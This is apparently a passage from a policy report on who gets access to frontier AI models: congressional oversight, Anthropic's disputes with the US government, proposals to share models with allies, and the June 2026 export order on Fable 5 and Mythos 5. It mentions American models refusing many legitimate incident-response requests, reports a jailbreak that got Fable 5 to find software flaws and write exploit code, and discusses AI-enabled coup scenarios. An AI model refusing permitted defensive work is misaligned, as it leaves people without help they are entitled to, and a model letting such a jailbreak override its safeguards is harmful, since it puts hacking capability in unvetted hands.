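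Some executive bodies had early access to new models before the order. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the Commerce Department's standards institute already had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to receive major models before and after release. Three days after the order, the president told the national security agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models broadly available to their staff.

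The administration's stated reasons are stronger cybersecurity, protection for critical infrastructure and continued American leadership in AI (White House, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026). These are serious reasons, and they fit Forethought's advice to give cyber capabilities to defenders first. Published tests might also show attackers which skills to look for.

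But Forethought also wants legislators from all major parties to know the results of such tests. The results can be shared with Congress without being made public, since its intelligence committees already handle secrets. The order does not require reporting to those committees. CRS points out that the order does not define a covered frontier model and that companies could decline to take part.

Congress does have one practical way to find out more, through its control of funding. The order relies on money that Congress has already approved, and CRS notes that in the 2027 budget the Treasury did not specifically request money for its new clearinghouse for software flaws. If the clearinghouse needs more money, the committees that fund it could ask for test results in return. This would be much easier than passing a law on frontier AI.

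### Unpublished rules

The order gave officials 60 days to design the voluntary framework. They reportedly finished it in early August 2026 but declined to publish it, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. Outsiders can see only the order and what companies choose to disclose about particular launches.

OpenAI made one such disclosure when it introduced GPT-5.6 on 26 June. It said it was starting with a small group of partners at the government's request and had told the government who they were. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had planned an open launch. The Center also cites an Axios report that the administration cleared a broad release on 8 July.

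The Center, a think tank that has often criticised this administration, argues the result is a licensing system that Congress never voted for. Two weeks before OpenAI's launch, the Commerce Department used export controls against two of Anthropic's models, and the Center thinks every other developer understood the threat. The Center imagines a government secretly making the Republican National Committee, but not the Democratic National Committee, a trusted partner before an election.

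There is no evidence that this has happened, and the Center presents it only as a possibility. The claim about licensing has better support. OpenAI's account shows that a government request changed who could use a model and when. It doesn't show what would have happened if OpenAI had refused, and the administration denies that it approves releases. But a company that has just watched the government act against a rival may not want to risk refusing. The example of the two parties matters because, if the administration did favour one, the other would have no published list or standard with which to prove it.

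On 3 August five Democratic senators wrote to the administration about these restrictions. They were Kirsten Gillibrand, Adam Schiff, Mark Warner, Chris Coons and Mark Kelly (Washington Examiner, *Senate Democrats ask Trump administration for answers on advanced AI models*, 2026). The senators asked nine questions and requested answers within 30 days (Office of Senator Adam Schiff, 2026). They asked what standards the administration uses, which laws it relies on, which officials decide and how a company can appeal. They also asked how officials record the model changes they request informally, since federal law requires the government to keep records.

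The senators accept that the administration may have had real security concerns, but they object that its decisions are secret and unpredictable, which could push customers towards Chinese models. They argue that an executive using powers Congress delegated must keep Congress fully informed, and they want Congress to write the review process into law. They also ask whether independent experts could take part in the testing.

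The senators' letter requests information, which is the weakest kind of sharing, and does not ask for Congress to have the models. The senators belong to the minority party, so they can embarrass officials who ignore them but can't force an answer without help from the majority. Congress is therefore weak as a single check, since a committee chair from the president's party could hold a hearing on these questions but may prefer not to.

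### When the executive drops a supplier

A legislature that rents its AI also has to worry about what the executive might do to its supplier. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon is the best available test case. The dispute began in late December 2025, according to MeriTalk's summary of a CRS report of 31 July 2026. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes, and Anthropic objected to its use for mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, and President Trump told federal agencies to cut ties with the company.

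Anthropic's two lawsuits had produced conflicting results by the end of July. Judge Lin in California granted Anthropic an injunction while that case continued, but three judges of the federal appeals court in Washington declined to halt the Pentagon's restrictions. The Supreme Court may have to resolve the conflict, and until it does, suppliers can't be sure how far the courts will protect them.

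The House still allowed staff to use Claude in August 2026, according to the Post, months after the president had told executive agencies to stop using products from its maker, Anthropic. Congress approves AI tools separately from the executive branch, which had slowed its adoption of AI but also meant that the president's order did not apply to House staff. House offices could also choose among products from several companies, as Forethought recommends.

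The Senate's March memo left out Claude, and AEI's *Can Congress Use AI* confirms that the House had approved Claude and the Senate had not. The memo gives no reason for the omission. The Senate may not have finished reviewing Claude, but the local broadcaster WDBO noted that Anthropic was in a dispute with the administration at the time. If the dispute contributed to the omission, the executive influenced a legislature's choice of tools without giving it an order.

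Having several suppliers does not help a legislature if the executive can restrict any of them. After the export order of June 2026, Anthropic disabled the two affected models for all customers, including any House office that used them. The executive can also influence suppliers by offering them far more business than Congress can. The Pentagon's agreement with Anthropic was worth up to $200 million, over a thousand times the House spending on AI tools that POPVOX could find. A company with that much at stake might hesitate to help a committee investigate the Pentagon. There is no evidence that any company has refused such help, but a legislature would be safer with its own budget and a contract that the executive cannot cancel.

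### An office assistant and an early look

An ordinary chatbot also can't do some of the work for which the executive tests new models. According to the senators' letter, for example, Hugging Face had to use a Chinese model to investigate the July attack on the company because American models refused too many of its requests. If hackers broke into the House's network, security staff with only the office chatbot might face the same refusals. They would need a less restricted version, and under the order the executive and the developer choose who gets early access to covered models.

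The House will usually get a new model later than the executive does. The 30 days may be the smaller part of the delay, because trusted partners get access next and the House's own review can take over a year. Congress could shorten that review without the president's involvement. Wilson proposes a fast route for low-risk tools and for updates to products the House has already approved. Her requests, which also cover training and trials at the research agencies, total $2.15 million.

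Even with faster approval, Congress would not have the results of the executive's tests. Britain's AISI is also part of the executive, but it publishes some of its findings. In December 2025 it reported vulnerabilities in every system it had tested. According to MeriTalk, CRS cited this finding in its July report on the Anthropic dispute. Congress's own researchers could use a foreign government's test results because AISI had published them, whereas the NSA's tests are classified.

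An American version could go further than publication by having the NSA brief the senior members of both parties on the intelligence committees each time it designates a model. Technical staff with clearances could also watch the tests. Congress would then learn what the executive can now do while there was still time to object, without having to hold a dangerous model itself. Members would still have to be willing to object to a president of their own party.

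## The case for the leading state giving other states access

One reason to let other governments use American frontier models is that their leaders have no party tie to an American president. In the usual proposal, American developers keep the weights and foreign governments get monitored access. Supporters expect this to help foreign governments resist a seizure of power in the United States, and to keep any one country from getting far ahead of the others. They also think the United States could ask for safety commitments in return. These arguments are separate, since a government that would never confront Washington over a coup might still make safety commitments in exchange for access.

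### Foreign governments as a check on Washington

Forethought's report on AI-enabled coups warns that whoever seized power in a country far ahead in AI might effectively control the rest of the world. Foreign governments would therefore have a strong reason to prevent a coup in the United States, and an American president can't dismiss their judges or intelligence chiefs.

In one of Forethought's scenarios, a head of state with sole access to the best AI uses it to launch a cyberattack on critical infrastructure, blames a foreign power, and invokes emergency powers. His own investigators might not dare to contradict him, but an allied intelligence agency with comparable tools could trace the attack and give its evidence to legislators and the press. A trusted ally would be best placed to do this because few people would believe the accused country.

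An ordinary model may not be enough for this work, because a president who keeps a much better one may be able to hide an attack from anyone using last year's version. Forethought therefore wants the trusted foreign officials who receive strategic tools to get the same access as the head of state and the company's executives. Where that is impossible, it wants several trusted parties to see logs of how the leader's side uses the capability. If the US government merged the country's AI developers into one project, allied nations would ideally help oversee it.

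Equal access would still leave the ally dependent on a service in the plotter's country, and the plotter could shut off the ally's account on the day of the coup. The ally would do better to use the access early, because if its security staff spend a year finding and fixing flaws in its networks, the fixes stay in place after the account closes.

Access also carries a risk for the leading state, because a tool that helps a foreign ministry uncover a plot in Washington could also help it interfere in an American election. Several independent parties would have to monitor the tool's use, and some allies would dislike that. An ally that relies on American troops may also keep quiet about what it finds. Foreign access is therefore better for exposing a power grab early than for stopping one, and it works only if some recipients are independent enough to risk angering Washington.

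### When one country outgrows the rest

A country could also dominate others without a coup. *The free world must prevail*, part of *Situational Awareness* (2024), argues that states with superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, would completely dominate states without it. It compares their advantage to that of the American-led coalition in the Gulf War, whose military technology was 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army at the time.

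Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) describes a peaceful route to dominance. Economies now grow by a fairly steady percentage each year, so a country twice as large as its neighbour tends to stay twice as large. If AI and robots could do all work, a country could use its output to build more of them, which would produce more output, and its growth rate would rise. Forethought illustrates this with the formula Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t), where Y₀ is an economy's starting output, t is time and k is a constant.

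Suppose two economies that don't trade start with 60% and 40% of their combined output. By the time the first has grown a hundredfold, the second has slightly less than tripled, and the first produces about 98% of the total. If countries can trade, one needs more than half of world output to pull away, because the others could otherwise form a larger trading bloc. The United States has about a quarter. Forethought thinks a rise like Britain's during the Industrial Revolution could increase the US share to about 70%.

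The post calls itself speculative and notes that most economists don't expect AI to speed up growth this much. Its most convincing objection is that followers can copy the leader. If workers in a German factory use an American model to learn how to build better robots, the robots and much of the skill end up in Germany. To prevent this, the US government would have to block many profitable sales, which would take a large and well-coordinated effort. A leading state could therefore do a lot to reassure others just by letting its companies sell to them.

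The terms of sale matter too. With several American suppliers, competition could leave most of the profit with the German factory. A single supplier could charge monopoly prices and might tell its models not to help customers copy the technology. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* argues that leaks and spying will also fall once AI systems replace the human researchers who know the secrets. If so, other countries would depend more on what the leader chose to share.

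Monitored access could even widen the gap. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a study for the research organisation RAND, models a leading and a following economy and tracks the gaps between them in technology, AI use and hardware. In many simulations the gaps close. In others, using AI produces data that improves it and income that pays for more hardware. In one example, AI is only as productive as a person and technological advantages fade quickly, but a six-month head start still produces an income gap that widens over 20 years, because use improves the technology so strongly.

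If foreign customers' data and payments go to American developers, selling access abroad could strengthen the leader as well as the customer. To offset this, a recipient would need some way to keep its data, or to build its own hardware with the money it saved. Sytsma finds that a follower gains most by acting while the gap is small, and that little helps once AI has begun to improve itself rapidly. Many of the inputs to Sytsma's model are guesses, and it assumes that AI can fully replace human labour and that nobody loses control of it. The model therefore shows that a lasting lead is possible, but it can't be used to estimate how likely one is.

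Access would probably keep other countries from becoming economically irrelevant, but it would not make them the leading state's equals. A country that wants equality has more reason to consider joint ownership.

### Trading access for commitments

The leading state may want something in return for access. Justen's *Sharing the AI Windfall* treats access as one item in a bargain and compares it to the Marshall Plan, through which the United States helped rebuild Western Europe and gained stronger allies and new markets.

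The United States might start by offering a middle power with a promising AI programme monitored access to a model that the public can't use. It could add money, power grids, defences against cyberattacks and engineered diseases, or a promise of military protection. The United States can also adjust how much AI it shares. Justen suggests models for a single purpose such as healthcare, models one to three generations old, slower service, or chips that can run a model but not train one.

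An old model may be a poor offer because open-weight models lag the best closed ones by only a few months, so the recipient might be able to download something equally good for free. Justen would reply that the US government may restrict frontier AI so heavily that even an old model is better than anything on the market. If it doesn't, the United States has to offer a recent model.

The middle power would then make promises. It might stop its companies from spreading AI weapons, agree not to steal model weights, and let inspectors into its data centres. The largest promise would be to give up its own frontier programme. Either side could break the deal:

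| Promise | How someone could cheat | What would make cheating harder |
|---|---|---|
| The United States provides access | It slows the service or holds back its best model once the other programme has closed | A record of keeping its word, and a deposit with a neutral party that it would lose |
| The United States provides protection | It stays out of the war when one comes | A treaty, and a record of defending other allies |
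| The recipient controls proliferation | It lets a company pass tools or chips to a third country | Inspections, logs of how people use the shared model, and loss of access |
| The recipient runs no rival programme | It trains in a hidden data centre, or trains a new model on the shared one's answers | Inspections, and chips that block training runs above an agreed size |

If a recipient cheats, the United States can end its access, but the recipient has to worry that the United States will end it even if the recipient complies. Justen therefore proposes small steps that each side can reverse. China, for instance, could halt a programme without dismantling it and restart if the United States broke its word. This makes the deal easier to sign but less valuable, since a programme that can restart quickly is still a threat.

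Justen distinguishes sharing AI's benefits from sharing power, such as by handing over model weights, offensive weapons or a veto on development. A state will probably want power in exchange for giving up its own frontier programme. Without it, China might fear ending up with nothing and even see reason to attack American data centres before the United States gained an overwhelming lead. Monitored access seems a fair exchange for smaller promises, such as guarding chips and policing misuse. Even rivals can sometimes agree on narrow points. The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal* (2026) reports that Washington and Beijing agreed in November 2024 not to delegate decisions about nuclear weapons to AI, although neither had to give the other any technology.

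If Washington rewards states for giving up AI programmes, other states may start programmes just to have something to give up. O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace" proposal, which Justen describes, partly avoids this risk because members receive benefits that offset the burden of regulating AI safely, and a country with no frontier programme could also qualify. Shared technology can also spread, as critics say civilian nuclear technology did under Atoms for Peace.

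The US government doesn't own the models it would be offering, so it would have to buy access for other countries or persuade developers to provide it. Justen accepts that the benefits may go mostly to companies.

The hardest problem is that if AI made the leading state so powerful that it could break any promise with almost no consequences, other states might refuse every offer, including ones that would help them. Justen leaves this problem unsolved. The United States would have to make such deals early, while it still needs something from the other states.

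### Amodei's coalition of democracies

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, made the best-known proposal of this kind in *Policy on the AI Exponential* in June 2026. He proposed that democracies form a coalition and make membership increasingly attractive. He thinks a country three years behind in powerful AI might be like an army of medieval swordsmen facing World War II Marines.

Coalition members would share chips and chipmaking equipment freely with each other and deny them to adversaries. They would coordinate safety rules, spread AI's economic benefits and defend one another with AI. They would also have to reject AI-powered repression and adopt safeguards at home. The coalition would start with democracies that already share its values, then admit other countries willing to meet its standards, ideally the whole world. The offer is more specific about chips than about models,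 and it gives no member a right to the newest models.

Amodei also has a commercial interest in the coalition, whose members could buy from his company, Anthropic, while denying chips to its Chinese competitors. He has held the underlying view since at least 2025, when Anthropic argued that democratic societies must lead in AI so that authoritarian countries could not use it for global military dominance.

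Amodei's latest statement, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), is more open to rivals, at least on safety. It calls for slower progress in AI capabilities, and the last of its three steps is for democracies to try to coordinate with authoritarian governments while taking seriously the difficulty of checking compliance. Amodei still wants the United States to keep its lead. Coordination might give China some influence over the pace of AI development, but he does not offer it American models or chips.

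If the leading state shares AI only with its allies, the coalition could gain the concentrated control that sharing is meant to prevent. Forethought estimates in its growth post that the United States and its allies already produce more than half of world output. If they shared AI only with each other, they could together outgrow the rest of the world. Coalition members might also go on to exclude each other. If 51 of 100 equal partners can exclude the other 49, then 26 of the 51 could later exclude the remaining 25. Forethought thinks a shared ideology could prevent such a split within the coalition, but that wouldn't help the 49 already excluded.

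Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, asks how China would react if the United States gained the overwhelming advantage that Amodei wants. If China expected to remain permanently weaker, it might race harder, or do something worse. Amodei could answer that his proposed coalition is open to any country that meets its standards. But China's leaders would have to change how they govern to join, and they may see that as a demand for surrender.

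The Toda Peace Institute's *The limits of a coalition of democracies* instead proposes that a body with wider legitimacy, working with the United Nations, should have the power to certify and restrict the most dangerous systems. This would make it harder for the founding members to change the entry test to keep out applicants they disliked. But it would also give a say to governments that Amodei wants to contain.

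The closest thing to such a coalition today has not applied his political test. In November 2026 the United States and nine partners in Pax Silica, an American-led supply chain initiative, signed a declaration on protecting the supply chains behind AI. According to VOA, the signatories include Britain, Japan, South Korea and India, but also Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, which are ruled by monarchs. They promise to work together against the theft and smuggling of sensitive AI technology. The declaration is about securing supplies, so it doesn't specify which members would get the best models. It does suggest that Washington may give more weight to money, energy and location than to elections when it chooses partners.

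### China's claim that AI should benefit everyone

When asked about the declaration, Mao Ning, a spokesperson for China's foreign ministry, said AI should benefit all humanity. She opposed dividing countries by ideology or forming closed, exclusive groups, VOA reports. The state newspaper *China Daily* had made a similar complaint about Amodei's September plan, writing that "a global AI-safety framework that excludes China is not quite global," according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development*.

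The principle of universal sharing is generous but vague. A country that believes in it could share only cheap medicines or hand over its best model. Mao's statement does not commit China to share its most capable systems with foreign governments or let them inspect its laboratories. China also has an obvious interest in universal sharing while American export controls keep it from getting the best chips.

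Countries outside the rivalry have a similar complaint. In *AI slow down*, an article in India's Business Standard, Kumari (2026) warns that if the United States and China set the pace, everyone else could have less influence over the rules. More access alone would not solve this, because a customer can use a model without having any say in how its developer tests it. One remedy on Justen's list that would take few resources is to let other governments add their own tests to those that American models must pass.

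The United States also has a selfish reason to offer access widely. McFaul, a former American ambassador to Russia, argues in *How To Manage Tech Competition with China* that developing countries reliant on Chinese goods and investment will not join an American bloc, especially if the United States gives them no alternative. He thinks warnings about communism will not dissuade them from using cheaper Chinese AI. A country whose hospitals and ministries depend on Chinese models would have little reason to accept American safety conditions later.

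### What access does to power inside the recipient

Access that balances power between countries can still make a ruler stronger at home. Forethought points out that governments often have legal powers they lack the staff to use fully. Cheap AI labour would remove that limit, so a ruler could carry out the kind of selective prosecution O'Keefe describes, and could even replace the officials who run elections.

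Governments that live on oil revenue often become less accountable because they depend less on taxpayers, and Forethought expects that large revenues from AI could have the same effect. Aid paid into a ruler's treasury might therefore weaken his citizens' power over him, even if he never used an AI model for surveillance. Justen mentions paying citizens directly, which would avoid this problem.

Amodei would make domestic safeguards a condition of membership. Those he proposes for the United States include oversight of autonomous weapons by courts and legislatures, and a ban on using fully autonomous weapons at home. He also wants to stop governments from buying personal data in bulk for surveillance. Anyone facing legal or regulatory action would have access to AI at least as capable as what the government uses in the case. This last rule would share power within the recipient country as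 well as between countries. Amodei notes that US law still allows the bulk purchases, so the United States would not yet meet all of these conditions.

The leading state could go further and write domestic oversight into each access agreement, though this works only with monitored access. When an interior ministry got a model, parliament, the courts, the national auditor and the opposition would get the same model on separate accounts, with enough computing power to use it. A parliamentary committee would receive the ministry's logs. If the ministry blocked the committee, the supplier could suspend the ministry's account while hospitals and parliament kept theirs.

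These terms would do little in a dictatorship, where the ruler chooses the members of parliament and could read their questions. Narrow models for medicine or farming would be a safer offer there, although even these could free up money for the police. The terms are more likely to work in a country where an elected leader has begun to weaken the courts but judges and opposition parties can still act. The judges and parties would have their own reasons to defend the agreement, and they could tell the supplier if the ministry broke it.

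The weak point is that Washington might not enforce the terms against a useful partner. A ruler who hosts an American military base or a large data centre could threaten to switch to a Chinese supplier. An ally might also object that the logs would show a foreign power how its government works, so an independent reviewer may have to hold them. The United States will have more influence over the terms before a ministry gets access than after it comes to rely on the system.

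## Whether access granted by another state can be relied on

In the spring and summer of 2026, organisations outside the United States gained access to Anthropic's most capable models, lost it in one evening, and later regained some of it. This is the closest thing so far to a test of whether allies can depend on American AI, though only a partial one, because nobody had signed an agreement of the kind that Justen or Amodei proposes. Anthropic had offered access to organisations it trusted, and the US government had allowed it.

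### Project Glasswing goes abroad

Anthropic began Project Glasswing in April with Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too good at hacking to release to the public. At first only the American and British governments and about 50 organisations, most of them American, could use it, according to Information Age, the magazine of the Australian Computer Society. The partners searched their own software for flaws and soon found more than 10,000 serious ones. Anthropic reportedly briefed Australian agencies about the model but did not let them use it.

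On 2 June Anthropic announced that about 150 more organisations in more than 15 countries would join Project Glasswing, bringing the total to roughly 200. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) describes several weeks of work with the US government and others before the expansion. The new organisations included suppliers of power, water and healthcare, and Anthropic estimated that a major attack on most of them could affect over 100 million people. Each had to meet security requirements before it got access, so some were probably still waiting when the trouble began ten days later.

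Anthropic's announcement did not name the countries, although the Free Press Journal reported that the company's blog had named India. Australia's participation is the best documented, because the Australian Signals Directorate, an intelligence agency, publicly welcomed it and Anthropic confirmed that Australian organisations would take part. The other names come from a Financial Times report that cited one unnamed person. Glenbrook's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries* repeats them: Belgium, Canada, France, Germany, India, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, South Korea, Spain, Sweden and Switzerland. A country on the list may have had only a bank or a power company in the programme, not a ministry.

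Accounts conflict on whether ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, got access to Anthropic's models. The Financial Times reported that ENISA and NATO would both get access. The German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* describes an agreement in early June to give ENISA the newer Mythos 5. The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026) reports both that ENISA was negotiating for access and that it lost access. On 1 July a European Commission spokesperson was still looking forward to more talks with Anthropic about Mythos, so ENISA may have been promised access but not yet received it.

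### The order of 12 June

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of a newer model. Fable 5 was for the public and had strong safeguards against misuse. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of Glasswing partners. Three days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic by letter to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including the company's own foreign employees.

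Anthropic then shut off both models for everyone, though its older models kept working. The order took effect at once, and the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. Blocking foreign internet addresses would not have been enough, because foreign nationals could also be using the models from inside the United States. American customers therefore lost access too, as did parts of the National Security Agency, according to a Nextgov/FCW report relayed by GovCon Wire.

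*June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) describes how the decision came about. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, reportedly told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent about a jailbreak (a way of prompting a model that gets around its safeguards) in Fable 5. Senior officials asked Amodei to withdraw both models voluntarily, and the Commerce Department acted after he refused.

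The department used an "is-informed" letter, a private notice to one company that it needs an export licence. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's Bureau of Industry and Security, later told a House committee that such letters don't need sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments (S&P Global, 2026). No other department reviewed this letter. The officials who manage relations with allies therefore had no guaranteed say in a decision that cut off every ally at once.

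Kessler said the government had acted on its own evaluation of the risks of spreading the model, not because of a phone call. According to a Reuters report carried by The Indian Express, officials worried about military intelligence users in China, Russia and other countries of concern. The worry was reasonable because Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, so a method that completely removed Fable's safeguards would have given the public the hacking capabilities that Anthropic was reserving for vetted partners. Three days after release, officials could not be sure how completely the method removed the safeguards.

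The Amazon researchers' findings were limited, at least by Anthropic's account. They had got Fable 5 to identify some software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every model the company tried could write the same demonstration, including its own much weaker Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. Anthropic ran these tests itself and was preparing to sell shares to the public, so it had reason to find the problem small. But the company also reports that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, tested the safeguards and agreed they were extraordinarily strong.

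Within a week, more than 100 senior cyber experts from the United States and allied countries signed an open letter asking Washington to lift the restrictions. They objected that the order hurt collective defence by taking a tool away from people who protect allied networks. Restricting access by nationality is also hard to justify, because a jailbreak works as well for an American criminal as for a foreign one. If the order had been aimed at the jailbreak itself, Washington would have asked Anthropic to withdraw Fable for everyone until it had a fix.

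*Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) explains why the order took this awkward form. Export law regulates things that cross borders, but the weights of Mythos 5 never left the country, and foreign users received only its answers. The government could treat an answer to a foreigner as an export even if the foreigner was in California. Whether the law clearly supports this is still open to debate.

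### Americans first

White House officials initially wanted a guarantee that nobody could get around the guardrails on any of Anthropic's frontier models, which security experts thought might be impossible. They settled for less, and on 26 June the Commerce Department let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies, federal agencies and laboratories. Lutnick's letter also covered the foreign employees of those organisations, but foreign organisations, such as French banks, still could not use the model.

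On 30 June the department lifted the controls on both models, 18 days after imposing them, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day.

| Period in 2026 | American organisations | Foreign organisations |
|---|---|---|
| 9–12 June | Fable 5 for all; Mythos 5 for a few partners | Fable 5 for all; no confirmed access to Mythos 5 |
| 12–26 June | Neither model | Neither model |
| 26–30 June | Mythos 5 for more than 100 approved organisations | Neither model |
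| From 1 July | Fable 5 for all; Mythos 5 for approved organisations | Fable 5 for all; Mythos 5 subject to further talks |

The law no longer required the talks in the table's last entry. Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) quotes Lutnick's letter of 30 June, under which neither model still needed an export licence. Yet on the same day Anthropic was still coordinating with the government over which foreign partners could have Mythos 5. Washington therefore kept a say over foreign access after its formal order had ended. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) calls the approach volatile, but notes that many allies would welcome the reversal. It is unclear whether every foreign partner got Mythos 5, or when.

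In return, Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases, though the filter also blocks more harmless requests. It promised the government expanded early access to models that matter for national security, staff to work beside government testers, and a significant amount of computing power for government research. Lutnick warned that his department "reserves the right to reevaluate" if the company fell short. The American executive therefore ended the dispute with better access than before. The allies' access now depends on whether Anthropic keeps these promises, although the allies were not party to the agreement.

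### What allied governments did

The European Commission's first response was diplomatic. Its spokesperson Thomas Regnier told Euronews that emergency measures must not discriminate against partners, The Decoder reports. *EU calls for cooperation on frontier AI* (Newman, 2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's digital chief, called Europe an economic opportunity and not a security risk. The Commission then opened talks with the White House because Anthropic could no longer decide the matter alone.

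Meanwhile, the EU had access to OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, according to Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026). This let some defensive work continue, but Europe still depended on the US government because both OpenAI and Anthropic are American companies. OpenAI at first opened GPT-5.6 only to vetted American organisations, so a European agency that had switched from Anthropic two weeks earlier would have been shut out of the newest model again.

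Britain had a better claim to an exception than most countries. Its government was one of the first two with access to Mythos Preview, and its AI Security Institute helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the launch. This help did not protect Britain's access. Downing Street asked the White House to exempt Britain and was told there was "zero chance", The Next Web reports.

Omran Sharaf, an assistant foreign minister of the United Arab Emirates, told Axios that trusted partners should be included in making the rules, so that everyone applies similar standards, rather than having rules imposed on them. No Gulf state appears on the Financial Times list, so the Emirates may have lost access only to the public model. Japan and India do appear on it, but neither government has a confirmed place in Glasswing, and it is unclear what either used during the shutdown. Both went on to sign the Pax Silica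 declaration in November, so the order evidently did not end their interest in working with Washington.

The calls for self-reliance were loudest in France. Gabriel Attal and Jordan Bardella, who are political opponents, both made them, as did Geert Wilders in the Netherlands, according to AI Frontiers' *What Export Controls on Anthropic's Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (2026). French leaders urged the government to speed up its support for Mistral, the French AI developer. The French AI and Digital Council's note *Dependence Day?* (2026), published three days after the order, treats it as a further step towards making such cut-offs normal.

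Plans that changed because of the order are harder to find. DigiconAsia points out that the Commission had proposed its Tech Sovereignty Package, which aims to reduce dependence on American technology, about ten days before the shutdown. The order can't have caused the package, though it gave supporters a better argument for it. In July the Commission published an action plan on cybersecurity and AI that seeks stronger testing in Europe and more structured access to advanced systems, so at least part of Europe's response to unreliable access was to seek better access.

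European governments are also replacing some American software. France's domestic intelligence agency announced in June that it was dropping Palantir, an American data-analysis company, for a French firm. But a frontier model is much harder to replace than a data-analysis tool. The Decoder notes that European AI companies have fallen behind and that Europe lacks large data centres and the electricity to run them. These obstacles are one reason some middle powers are considering a joint effort.

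According to MeriTalk, the Congressional Research Service concluded in its July report that the withdrawal had renewed efforts abroad to rely less on American AI. The order made an existing policy more popular, but it will take years to find out whether that produces a model good enough to switch to.

### Pax Silica and the chip rule

Allies stayed in American initiatives rather than leaving in retaliation. In late June, while Fable 5 was still switched off, the EU and several European governments joined Pax Silica. A.J. Bhadelia, who handles government affairs for the Canadian developer Cohere, told Axios that governments would join, work with the American system where they could and "build around what we can't". Cohere wants to sell governments alternatives to American systems, but his description fits what they did.

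When Pax Silica began in December 2025, the State Department said the initiative would reduce "coercive dependencies", meaning reliance on suppliers who could use their position to pressure other countries. After the June order, a European official could reasonably ask whether relying on American models was such a dependency. But there is no sign that Washington used the order to extract anything from its allies, and the dispute was entirely with an American company.

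None of the reported terms of the San Francisco Declaration, which Pax Silica members signed on 15 November, gives a signatory access to a model or guarantees warning before another cut-off. The declaration covers sensitive technology and the security of ports, energy and computer networks. Anews reports that it also sets up working groups on innovation policy, AI adoption, supply chains and security. Signatories might be able to ask for access and warning through the working group on adoption.

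On the same day, the Bureau of Industry and Security released a new rule on chips. The bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed its release, an unusual admission because such rules are normally the bureau's job. The rule mainly targets Chinese companies that rent American chips in other countries. From 19 November, anyone supplying advanced chips to a data centre needs a licence if they know the centre will provide more than a set amount of computing power to a company headquartered in China or another restricted country.

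Three of America's nine partners, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and Israel, came under new US restrictions in the same week that they signed the declaration on securing AI supply chains. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that most shipments of these chips to Singapore and the United Arab Emirates now need a licence, as do those to Indonesia, Malaysia, Thailand and Brazil. Israeli chip designers cannot qualify for one of the rule's two trusted categories and face immediate disruption unless they already belong to the other.

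Companies can still buy the chips with a licence, which is required because of concern about chips reaching China. But American-owned buyers in Singapore and the other four countries outside the Gulf are exempt if the transactions are reported. A Singaporean company must therefore wait for permission to equip a data centre, while an American-owned company in Singapore need not. This makes it easier to rent AI from Americans than to build the capacity to run it independently.

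Owning chips doesn't remove American influence either. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), chips already installed abroad can need a new authorisation if the data centre starts renting them to a restricted customer. The American government can't switch those chips off with a letter, as it did with Fable 5, but it can punish their owner. On 20 November President Trump said he would not allow American companies to build data centres outside the United States, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). If he follows through, allies that hoped to host American data centres will have less to bargain with.

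The chip rule also repealed control 4E091 on model weights. *After Claude Fable 5 Ban*, an article on the European reaction, reports that the June order rested on this control, though Reddie notes that the bureau was not otherwise enforcing it. If the article is right, the administration has given up one legal basis for another such order. That should reassure allies only a little, because export law gives the department a lot of flexibility. Kessler told Congress in July that companies now know the bureau has tools to limit the spread of models if they don't follow the president's voluntary review process.

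### What Washington and Beijing agreed

The United States was never going to give China access to Mythos, so talks between the two concern a different kind of sharing. In September they agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" by November, using Trump's preferred name for AI (Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Bessent and the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng, also discussed an emergency mechanism for notifying each other of serious AI incidents. VOA reports that the mechanism was not yet working by mid-November and that officials relied mostly on direct contact.

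Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed no major military operation should begin without a human involved (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). This goes beyond the 2024 understanding, which covered only nuclear weapons. Trump also announced "joint guardrails" on AI, but neither government has explained what these will be or how they will apply. In its account, China promised greater cooperation on AI but gave few details.

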